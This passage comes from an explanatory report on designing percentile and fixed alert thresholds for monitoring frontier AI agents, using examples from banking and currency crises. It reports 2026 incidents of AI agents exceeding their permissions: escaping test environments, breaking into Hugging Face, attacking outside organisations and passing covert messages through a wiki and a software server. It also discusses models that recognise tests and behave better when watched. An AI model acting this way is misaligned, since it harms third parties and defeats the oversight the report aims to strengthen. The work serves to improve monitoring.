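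(0.02 × 0.80)/(0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016/0.065 ≈ 25%.

In 1,000 quarters there would be 20 events, 16 of them with an alert, and 49 false alarms. The rule catches most events and is rarely wrong in an ordinary quarter, but about three in four alerts are false because ordinary quarters are much more common.

Such a rule is still informative, because an alert raises the probability of an event from 2% to 25%, and a quarter without an alert lowers it to 0.4%. A 25% chance may justify an inspection, though perhaps not shutting down every agent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct alerts to 62%, whereas catching all 20 events would raise it only to 29%.

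The example also shows how slowly evidence accumulates. A thousand quarters is 250 years, and a single developer would have a 67% chance of seeing no event in five years of quarterly data.

### How costs change the best percentile

A higher percentile gives fewer false alarms but more misses, so the best choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose readings in ordinary quarters are normally distributed, and readings before an event have the same spread but average about 2.5 standard deviations higher. A threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary quarters then catches 80% of events, as in the example above. The table gives the mistakes expected in 1,000 quarters and their total severity, counting each false alarm as 1.

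| Percentile | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 50 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | 196 | 1.0 | 206 | 216 | 246 | **296** |
| 90th | 98 | 2.3 | 121 | 144 | **212** | 326 |
| 95th | 49 | 4.0 | 89 | **129** | 249 | 449 |
| 98th | 20 | 6.7 | **86** | 153 | 352 | 685 |
| 99th | 10 | 8.7 | 97 | 184 | 446 | 883 |

Of these five, the 95th percentile is the best choice when a miss is between about 11 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, even the median does better than the 80th percentile. Using the median would put the developer on alert half the time, so a permanent precaution might be more sensible than an alarm.

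The harm counted for a missed event should include only what an earlier alert could have prevented. If staff can stop only half of the events they are warned about, a warning is worth half as much as if they could stop them all, and a higher percentile may be best. How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on the response, so a yellow level that leads to an hour of reading can start at a lower percentile than a red level that stops a training run.

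### Signals before currency crises

Economists faced the same problem with currency crises, in which a country's currency loses much of its value or its central bank spends heavily to defend it. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) tracked monthly indicators, including exports and the real exchange rate. It recorded a signal when an indicator crossed its threshold, and counted the signal as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months. The sample covered 20 countries from 1970 to 1995 and contained 76 crises.

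The thresholds were percentiles. For each indicator, Kaminsky and colleagues looked for the percentile that worked best across all the countries, then applied it to each country's own history. The same percentile therefore required a larger movement in a volatile country than in a stable one. They compared percentiles by the noise-to-signal ratio:

(share of other months with a signal)/(share of pre-crisis months with a signal).

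A ratio of 1 means the indicator signals as often in calm periods as before crises, so it has no value as a warning. The rule with 80% hits and 5% false alarms has a ratio of 0.06. The best indicators included exports, the real exchange rate's deviation from its trend, and the ratio of broad money to a country's foreign reserves.

The 24-month horizon makes correct signals fairly easy to obtain. Up to 29% of the months in the sample fell within two years before a crisis, so an indicator that signalled at random could be right more than a quarter of the time. The noise-to-signal ratio corrects for this, but it ignores the relative harm of misses and false alarms. In the cost table above, the ratio falls from 0.21 at the 80th percentile to 0.02 at the 99th, so minimising it would mean choosing the 99th percentile even if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that borrowed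 the method would have to set a minimum share of events to catch, or explicitly weight misses against false alarms.

The system was built on dozens of crises, but its results were modest in an early test on new data, the Asian financial crisis. Edison extended the system in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, Edison's later work confirmed that the method can identify vulnerable countries but gives many false alarms and cannot predict when a crisis will come. The same paper cites a test by Berg and Pattillo, in which the method did better than random guessing and a standard regression model did only slightly better than the method.

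### Basel's traffic lights

Bank supervisors have a test that doesn't require any crises. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), they compare a bank's daily results with its value-at-risk, the amount its losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Each larger loss is an exception, and an accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. The current BIS rules assign a colour to the number of exceptions and raise the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement accordingly. The last two columns of the table follow from the binomial distribution.

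| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.02% | 3.0% |

*Backtesting exception KPI* explains that amber begins at the lowest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and red begins where this chance reaches 99.99%. A red result is therefore strong evidence against a model, but a green result is weak evidence in its favour, because a bank that exceeds its limit twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of green. Accurate and inaccurate models can both produce amber results, and SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the rules, encourages banks in that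 zone to provide more information before the supervisor acts.

A developer could apply the same test to its alerts. If 5% of months should be red, the test over 60 months gives a green result for up to five red months, amber for six to ten and red for eleven or more. These boundaries are approximate because they treat the threshold as exact, and a threshold estimated from a short window has a large error.

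The test counts only how often exceptions occur. It ignores how far each loss exceeds the limit, and it treats five exceptions in one week the same as five spread over a year. BIS's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also points out that the risk measure generally assumes a static portfolio, whereas a bank's actual results include the effects of trades made during the day, so the two don't match exactly.

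For AI alerts, the more serious gap is that the test doesn't use data on harmful events. A random number generator that turned 5% of months red would usually pass. Passing shows that the alerts are about as rare as the label "95th percentile" implies, but the developer needs data on harmful events to find out whether the alerts predict them.

### What could count as an event

Frontier AI has had either no events or tens of thousands, depending on how an event is defined. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework treats foreseeable events as systemic risks if they could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No known case of unauthorised action by an AI agent has done that much harm, so by this definition no warning rule could be credited with predicting an event.

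Legal reporting categories also fit some AI incidents poorly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the EU's reporting duties apply to models on the market, whereas the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research model. In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to leave messages for one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that this does not fit under security breaches or serious harm, the two categories in the EU code of practice.

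At the other extreme, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included failed attempts, as well as tests in which the companies tried to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm.

A definition between these extremes would be that an agent acted on a real outside system without authorisation. Six cases or groups of cases from 2026 fit it and have reasonably clear dates:

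| Case | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 accesses outside systems during a hacking test | January | August | By 10 September |
| Claude models attack outside organisations in three incidents | As early as April | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents write to Hugging Face with other users' credentials | 26 May | Staff noticed some forbidden internet access at about that time | 26 August |
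| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol target real people and projects in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 16 November |

The dates for OpenAI's first two cases come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* covers Anthropic's first three incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* gives the months when the fourth occurred and was discovered, and Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports its disclosure. The AISI figures are from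 Noqta's *UK AI Security Institute* (2026), and the September case is from IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Six cases are too few to measure a hit rate. If a rule had given a warning before five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would run from 36% to nearly 100%. Estimating a hit rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes around 60 independent events. The cases also belong to different companies, and each company's indicator can predict only that company's cases.

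The cases are also not independent. Anthropic's first three incidents came from one error, which gave agents internet access during tests that should have been offline. OpenAI's agents used the same internal software server, Artifactory, in May and July to exchange messages and reach the internet. According to OpenAI's report, the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model whose training overlapped with the earlier activity. In AISI's tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions came from Claude Mythos 5. All 19 happened within four days, so they amount to one event for a monthly indicator.

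More events exist, but they lack usable public dates. California sued OpenAI in November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. No court has tested the complaint's allegations, and IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, so a rule's score could change as the review proceeds.

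### Events that depend on someone looking

The record in the table depends heavily on detection. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to audit 141,006 test runs. That audit used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed the January case, which Anthropic found while preparing transcripts for METR.

This delay can reverse the score of an alert. Suppose Anthropic had a monthly indicator that turned red in March, shortly before the first of the three incidents. In a test run in June, that alert would have counted as a false alarm, because nobody yet knew of an incident. If the indicator had instead turned red in June, a test based on discovery dates would count the alert as a hit with a lead time of about a month, although at least one of the incidents had already happened. The developer should therefore score alerts by the date an incident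 occurred and repeat the test when new incidents are discovered.

The test can also mislead if the same monitors supply both the indicator and the events. A better detector would raise the indicator in one month and find more breaches over the next few, so the alert would seem to have predicted them. Victims' reports and network logs are more independent sources of events. Hugging Face, for instance, disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

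Lists of incidents have these problems too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. This probably reflects Anthropic's openness more than its share of all such incidents. METR chose another 18 as the most interesting cases from a quick review of its own tests, which had produced over 100 instances of cheating. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not catch or report.

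Even the best-documented event can be scored in several ways, depending on the time horizon. OpenAI's security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. With a two-week horizon, the first two alerts are hits, with lead times of fourteen and six days. With a one-week horizon, the 27 June alert is a false alarm. The 19 July alert came too late to be a warning, but it led to the discovery of the break-in.

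Neither early alert prevented the attack. In June, the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it, but resumed the cyber evaluations two days after the alert. The report omits how many similar alerts were false alarms, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

According to the same report, OpenAI re-examined a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack and measured how often agents communicated without authorisation. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. A percentile rule on the overall rate would probably not have raised an alert, but a rule on the rate of serious cases might have. This is only one run, examined in hindsight, but it is a reason to track serious misconduct separately.

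### Near misses, simulations and staged exercises

Near misses are the most natural substitute for harmful events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industry, where formal systems collect extensive data on accidents and near misses that investigators use to find causes. In a plausible example from the OpenAI record, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory on 8 May, and other agents succeeded with the same type of attack eighteen days later.

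A count of near misses predicts harm only if the barriers stay the same. Suppose agents try to leave their test environment 100 times a month and succeed 10 times. If a better barrier stops 9 of those 10, near misses rise from 90 to 99 while breaches fall from 10 to 1. The developer should count all attempts and separately record how many succeed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Such investigations could show whether near misses and breaches have the same causes.

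The "hazards" in the OECD's monitor are a poor source of near misses. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classes a news story about OpenAI's warning as a hazard because harm was plausible, even though no agent had attempted anything.

Simulations can produce many incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, according to Mills, so 10,000 runs would produce about 150 attempts. However, Anthropic had designed the task so that the model could not solve it without escaping, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to under 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product, Codex.

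Simulations are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often harm will occur. A developer could test whether versions with a high rate of misconduct in their logs also escape more often in a fixed simulation. But each version would count as only one data point, however many runs it completed, so twenty versions would be a small sample.

In a staged exercise, the developer plants misconduct in its own live systems without telling the people who respond to alerts. The developer then knows how many events there were, including those the monitors missed. If the monitors catch 40 of 50 staged attacks, the hit rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. This is far more precise than any estimate from the real cases, and it doesn't rely on one known attack, as OpenAI's replay did. However, the estimate assumes that staged attacks resemble real ones.

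Exercises can also test how people respond to alerts. According to California's complaint, the run in the September case continued for two hours after detection before reviewers intervened. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A surprise exercise would show whether teams follow this rule.

An exercise measures whether monitors and staff recognise misconduct while it is happening. It can't show whether a high monthly rate in June makes a breach in July more likely, because the developer chose the date of the attack.

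## Using percentile alerts beside fixed thresholds

A developer that cannot yet show that its alerts predict harm must still decide how to respond to them. The percentile alone gives little guidance. If agents have taken 8 unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs every month for two years, another month at 8 is rated green, whether or not that rate is acceptable. The developer needs a fixed threshold to judge whether it is acceptable.

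### The case for fixed thresholds

Other dangerous industries have used fixed thresholds for decades. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. This limit refers to the harm itself and stays the same after a run of bad years, and an outsider with the failure data can check whether an aircraft meets it.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold, because it limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, for example how well it can guide someone through making a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are only a proxy, since the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A compute threshold, such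 as the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ training operations, is an even cruder proxy, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that need closer examination.

One recommendation is that a company start with a risk threshold and use it to set a capability threshold. The company maps the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, estimates the capability level at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and makes that level its capability threshold. It then relies mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a strict rule. This is partly because there are few past incidents, and partly because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. But even a rough risk limit, if the company sets it in advance, makes it harder to argue later that whatever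 risk it has found is acceptable.

People still have to judge where to set a fixed threshold, and their judgements differ. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the tolerated yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### The case for moving thresholds

A percentile threshold is useful before anyone can make such a judgement. It can also stay informative after conditions have changed so much that comparing against a fixed baseline always gives the same result.

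Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, uses a credit-scoring model to show the second problem. The model was trained on loans made in 2008, and four monitors compared each later year with 2008. The combined alert was "low" in 2009 and 2010 and "critical" in every year from 2011 to 2018. The alarm was justified, since the share of borrowers who defaulted rose from 13% to 25% over the period. But when Solozobov corrupted the borrowers' data to simulate a further deterioration, the combined alert changed only in 2011; in the later years it was already at its maximum. A comparison with recent years might have detected the new problem.

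Another argument for moving thresholds is that companies find it harder to time their releases around them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) makes this argument by analogy with banking, where fixed limits encouraged banks to stay just within them. The argument is less convincing when the threshold is a percentile of a company's own readings. Once the latest reading is in, the company can calculate next month's threshold exactly, and it could release a riskier agent just after a few bad months, when the threshold is highest. A threshold that depends on other companies' readings is harder to predict.

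Moving thresholds can miss gradual increases in risk, as developers' safety policies already illustrate. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, contrasts baselines fixed at a certain date with "marginal" ones, which count only the risk a model adds to what existing tools make possible. With a marginal baseline, many small increases can add up without any of them counting as significant, which the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if ten models in turn each raise a risk by 3%, the total rise is 34%. In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess risk before safeguards, while OpenAI's policy allowed weaker safeguards under certain conditions if a competitor had released a similar system without comparable protection.

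### Alert thresholds and required controls

Google DeepMind's policy includes a fixed threshold for early warning. The policy defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could play a part in severe harm. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations", tests run often enough to give notice before a model reaches such a level. Version 2.0 of the policy, from February 2025, added an "alert threshold" for these tests, which flags when a model may reach a critical level. This alert depends on how close a model is to a dangerous capability, whereas a percentile alert depends on how far a reading is from past readings.

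In the same version, Google DeepMind also said it intended to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities over its predecessors. This is a sensible arrangement, in which an unusual change prompts a test and a fixed level determines what happens after it.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that early-warning evaluations were the core of its broader risk assessments. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, which are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. They resemble a yellow level below a red one, but their position depends on capability. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes them but notes that the policy still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

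A warning should also require a response. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, pairs each measure of risk with a measure of protection. A key risk indicator might be a model's score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator might be how well the company protects the model against theft. In the paper's fictional example, if a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must meet a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

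The three numbers depend on one another. If the company accepts less risk, it must either apply stronger controls at the same test score or require the existing controls at a lower score. If it cannot achieve the required controls, it must pause development. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to quantify the link between a test score and a risk.

Some of the suggested control indicators would produce a regular series, such as the number of jailbroken interactions per month. A percentile alert could show that a safeguard is getting worse before the number reaches its fixed limit. If the limit were 500 a month and past months had ranged from 40 to 60, a month with 90 would deserve attention even though it was far below the limit.

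Few companies have published quantitative thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. On quantitative thresholds for risk indicators, eight of the twelve scored 10% or below, mostly because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None scored above 10% on quantitative thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

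The ratings cover the commitments in the policies, so a company with good internal practice but a vague policy scores badly. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Even so, they weaken the argument that fixed thresholds are auditable. An outsider can't check a limit that has no number, and a published percentile rule would at least be precise.

### Mehta's system for the whole sector

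Mehta's July 2026 paper is the fullest published proposal for using moving thresholds in frontier AI. It adapts "macro-prudential" banking rules, which address risks that build up across many banks at once, to AI systems that developers use internally. One part of the proposal sends reports of dangerous findings through a government office to expert groups. The other sets safety requirements, or "buffers", according to three metrics.

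The first metric, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

In the first metric, ECAR, C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R are scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector. The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent experts and to those with fuller access. The third, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), measures from 0 to 1 how consistently the model behaves safely under adversarial prompts and in long tasks. A high ECAR, a low CRTH or a low ARS leads to stricter controls.

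Mehta works through an invented case, a research agent that about 400 researchers use inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The best estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the system uses the upper ends of the ranges:

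3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

This puts the agent in the strictest tier, where it needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing. It has 588:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

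The agent's robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The company therefore has to limit the agent's network access, suspend its ability to change code that feeds into production systems, stop adding users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

The weights favor openness, since the safety institute would need 1,030 hours to make up the missing 412 hours with its present access but only 412 with full access. However, the company could also make them up with 1,373 more hours from its own team, about two months' work for five people. Mehta suggests reducing the credit for testers who repeat what others have already tried.

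All the cut-offs in this example are fixed, and Mehta calls them illustrative. The base level of the buffers varies with trailing metrics over a window of weeks to a few quarters. Mehta chose this length to match the pace of AI progress, which is much faster than the credit cycle in banking. That window would be too short for a percentile rule with monthly data. Three quarters provide nine readings, so even a rule that alerts only at a new record would have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

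A Capability Surge Index would show when the whole sector is speeding up. It combines the recent rate of change in the leading companies' total ECAR with two faster inputs, which are results that cross a threshold on tests of dangerous capabilities and the rate of improvement on tests of AI agents. The government office would have to respond to the index in public but could decide differently, because the index, like the credit-to-GDP gap in banking, would not set requirements automatically. Fixed triggers supplement the trailing metrics by tightening controls at once if a model crosses a threshold declared in advance on a dangerous-capability test.

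The relative scales for autonomy and reach create a problem that Mehta presents as an advantage. Suppose a competitor releases an agent twice as autonomous as any before it. The new agent sets the top of the scale, so the autonomy score of the agent in the example falls by half. Its cautious ECAR drops to 3.2 × 10²⁵ and it leaves the strictest tier, although the agent itself has not changed. The most autonomous system always scores 1, so becoming more autonomous does not raise its ECAR. The index might therefore miss the kind of surge it is supposed to detect, unless the agent tests reveal it.

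Mehta raises the most serious objection to the system, that it could provide false assurance. The metrics are estimates built on other estimates, AI may develop too fast for supervisors to exercise judgement, and the US agency that would receive the reports is currently disinclined to enforce anything. Ratios and tiers could look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta responds by treating the metrics as instruments that pilot exercises still have to calibrate and could prove wrong. The objection still stands for now because the paper contains no empirical test.

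### How companies could manipulate the indicators

If an alert can delay a product, the company has a reason to avoid triggering it. One way is to let an indicator rise so slowly that the baseline rises with it. Suppose the monthly rate of unauthorised actions varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 per 10,000 runs, and that average rises by 0.05 a month, from 4.0 to 5.8 over three years. A rule that raises an alert when a reading exceeds all of the previous twenty would do so in about 10% of months, compared with 5% if the average were steady. The difference, about four alerts in three years instead of two, would be easy to miss.

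A company can also raise the baseline in advance. If it expects trouble from a new agent in June, it can count more actions as "unauthorised" in April and May, since two high readings are enough to raise the threshold. The company would also appear conscientious for reporting more misconduct.

Adding a second comparison, against a fixed baseline, remedies both problems. Developers have used fixed baselines in related areas, such as Anthropic's 2023 baseline, and the proposed common threshold for automated AI research also fixes its reference period. No developer has published a test of a fixed baseline alongside a rolling percentile.

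The same reading can be red or orange depending on the window and the percentile convention, so a company that chooses the window after seeing the readings can influence the alert level. To prevent this, the company can publish the full rule before the readings arrive and record every later change with the reason for it.

Current practice falls short of this even for fixed thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a change log or a justification. For instance, xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 left out. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. By contrast, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, including one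 on internal attempts to break its safeguards, which it completed in October 2026. These goals are research targets, but the same format would work for alert rules.

A company could also change the test. A new detector that misses more misconduct, or a test environment that gives agents fewer chances to misbehave, lowers the readings without making the agents safer. One safeguard is to re-run older models on the revised test, which METR has shown is at least partly practical by doing so with its own tasks. Mehta also proposes using standard tables to score autonomy and reach, and publishing both the company's own score and the standard one. This is modelled on a banking rule that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets can't go below 72.5% of the standard calculation. The rule was a response to banks choosing favourable assumptions. Nobody has tried an equivalent for AI, which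 doesn't yet have a standard calculation to compare with.

Selective reporting is the hardest to detect from outside. A company might leave out a bad month, citing technical problems, or publish only the most favourable of several tests. Under a percentile rule, however, leaving out high readings lowers future thresholds, so the company would have to hide more and more months. Without the 7 and the 8 in the invented series, for example, red would start just above 6 instead of 7.05. An independent rule-keeper can discourage omissions further by treating every missing reading as red, much as Mehta's system treats undisclosed access as the worst case.

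Outside audits are the usual remedy. Campos and colleagues want developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress the findings of outside evaluators, but all twelve companies in SaferAI's ratings scored 0% on this commitment. METR's work with Anthropic's internal data shows that auditors can get substantial access, though heavy redactions limit what others can check.

A company that wants a low risk estimate can also choose optimistic assumptions. Koessler and colleagues propose splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. Neither would know which estimate would keep the total risk below the limit.

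### Models that recognise tests

Readings can be misleading even if the company is honest. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that some models can now tell when they are in a test and change their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the measured rate of misconduct is

measured rate = true rate × (1 − w),

where w is the share of tests that the model recognises.

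A constant w would have little effect on a percentile, because it would lower all readings by the same proportion. But newer models may well be better at recognising tests. If the true rate doubles from 4 to 8 per 10,000 while w rises from 20% to 60%, the measured rate is 3.2 both times. The percentile alert stays green, as would a fixed threshold on the same test. If w were known, the developer could divide the measured rate by 1 − w to recover the true rate. But w is hard to measure, because a model can recognise a test without showing it.

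One safeguard is to track the ability itself. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Tracking it can show when test results have become less trustworthy, but it does not correct them.

Another safeguard is to compare test results with monitoring of real work. A model that misbehaves in 3 of 10,000 tests and 8 of 10,000 comparable real tasks probably recognises many of the tests. OpenAI already runs fixed tests and monitors real use, so it could make this comparison if the tasks were similar and the same detector scored both. The comparison also fails if the model behaves well whenever it suspects someone is watching. Outside testers with access to a model's internals may have a better chance of detecting this behaviour, which is a further reason for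 the access weights in Mehta's system.

### Responses by alert level

Alerts need responses chosen in advance, or each one leads to a new argument about what to do. Solozobov's credit-scoring system moves from more manual review to a more cautious lending policy, then to committee review, and finally to withdrawal of the model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold could have to notify its board or the regulator, who might have the power to veto the next step. The table adapts these ideas to the developer in the example.

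| Level | Possible response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Continue random checks and compare the reading with the fixed ceiling | Monitoring team |
| Yellow | Recheck the measurement, including the detector, the test version, the number of runs and late reports | Monitoring team |
| Orange | Read a sample of transcripts, increase human review and run additional tests | Manager responsible for the risk |
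| Red | Add no users or tools, restrict the riskiest uses and inform the board or regulator | Senior management |
| Above the fixed ceiling, whatever the colour | Pause the deployment until controls bring the rate back down | Nobody, because the rule already requires it |

Rechecking comes first because it takes little effort and changes in measurement often cause alerts. The responses up to orange are easy enough that frequent false alarms are tolerable. Restricting access is a greater burden, but companies do it. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. A single severe incident, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, should lead to an immediate response without going through the table.

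The ceiling has to override a green percentile because the percentile only compares a reading with the agents' own recent behaviour. Suppose the developer has decided that more than 6 unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs is unacceptable, and the last twenty months were all between 7 and 9. A new reading of 8 is green, although every month in the window exceeded the ceiling. If a green percentile could override the ceiling, the developer could make any rate count as acceptable by sustaining it for long enough.

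Growth in use is another reason to set fixed thresholds beside percentile alerts. At a steady rate of 4 unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs, a developer whose agents complete a million runs a day has 400 such actions a day. At ten million runs a day it has 4,000, but the percentile alert stays green because the rate hasn't changed. A fixed ceiling on the daily total would catch the increase.

The developer should also allow for sampling error when it compares a reading with the ceiling. With 15 unauthorised actions in 20,000 runs, the rate is 7.5 per 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.2 to 12.4. If the ceiling is 10, the developer cannot rule out that the true rate exceeds it. With 150 actions in 200,000 runs, the interval narrows to between 6.3 and 8.8, entirely below the ceiling. Comparing the upper end of the interval with the ceiling gives the developer a reason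 to collect more data.

A second, lower limit would help developers decide how seriously to take the colours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer could use percentile alerts mainly between its own two limits, where any worsening deserves attention but does not automatically require a pause. Below the lower limit, even a month rated red might need only a recheck.

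Neither limit protects against harm that the indicator doesn't measure. In one of Solozobov's tests, the outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans changed while the borrowers' data stayed the same. None of the four monitors could react, because they used only the borrowers' data and the model's scores. If an agent did damage through actions that its detector classifies as authorised, the indicator would likewise stay green and below the ceiling, so the developer still needs reports from users and victims.
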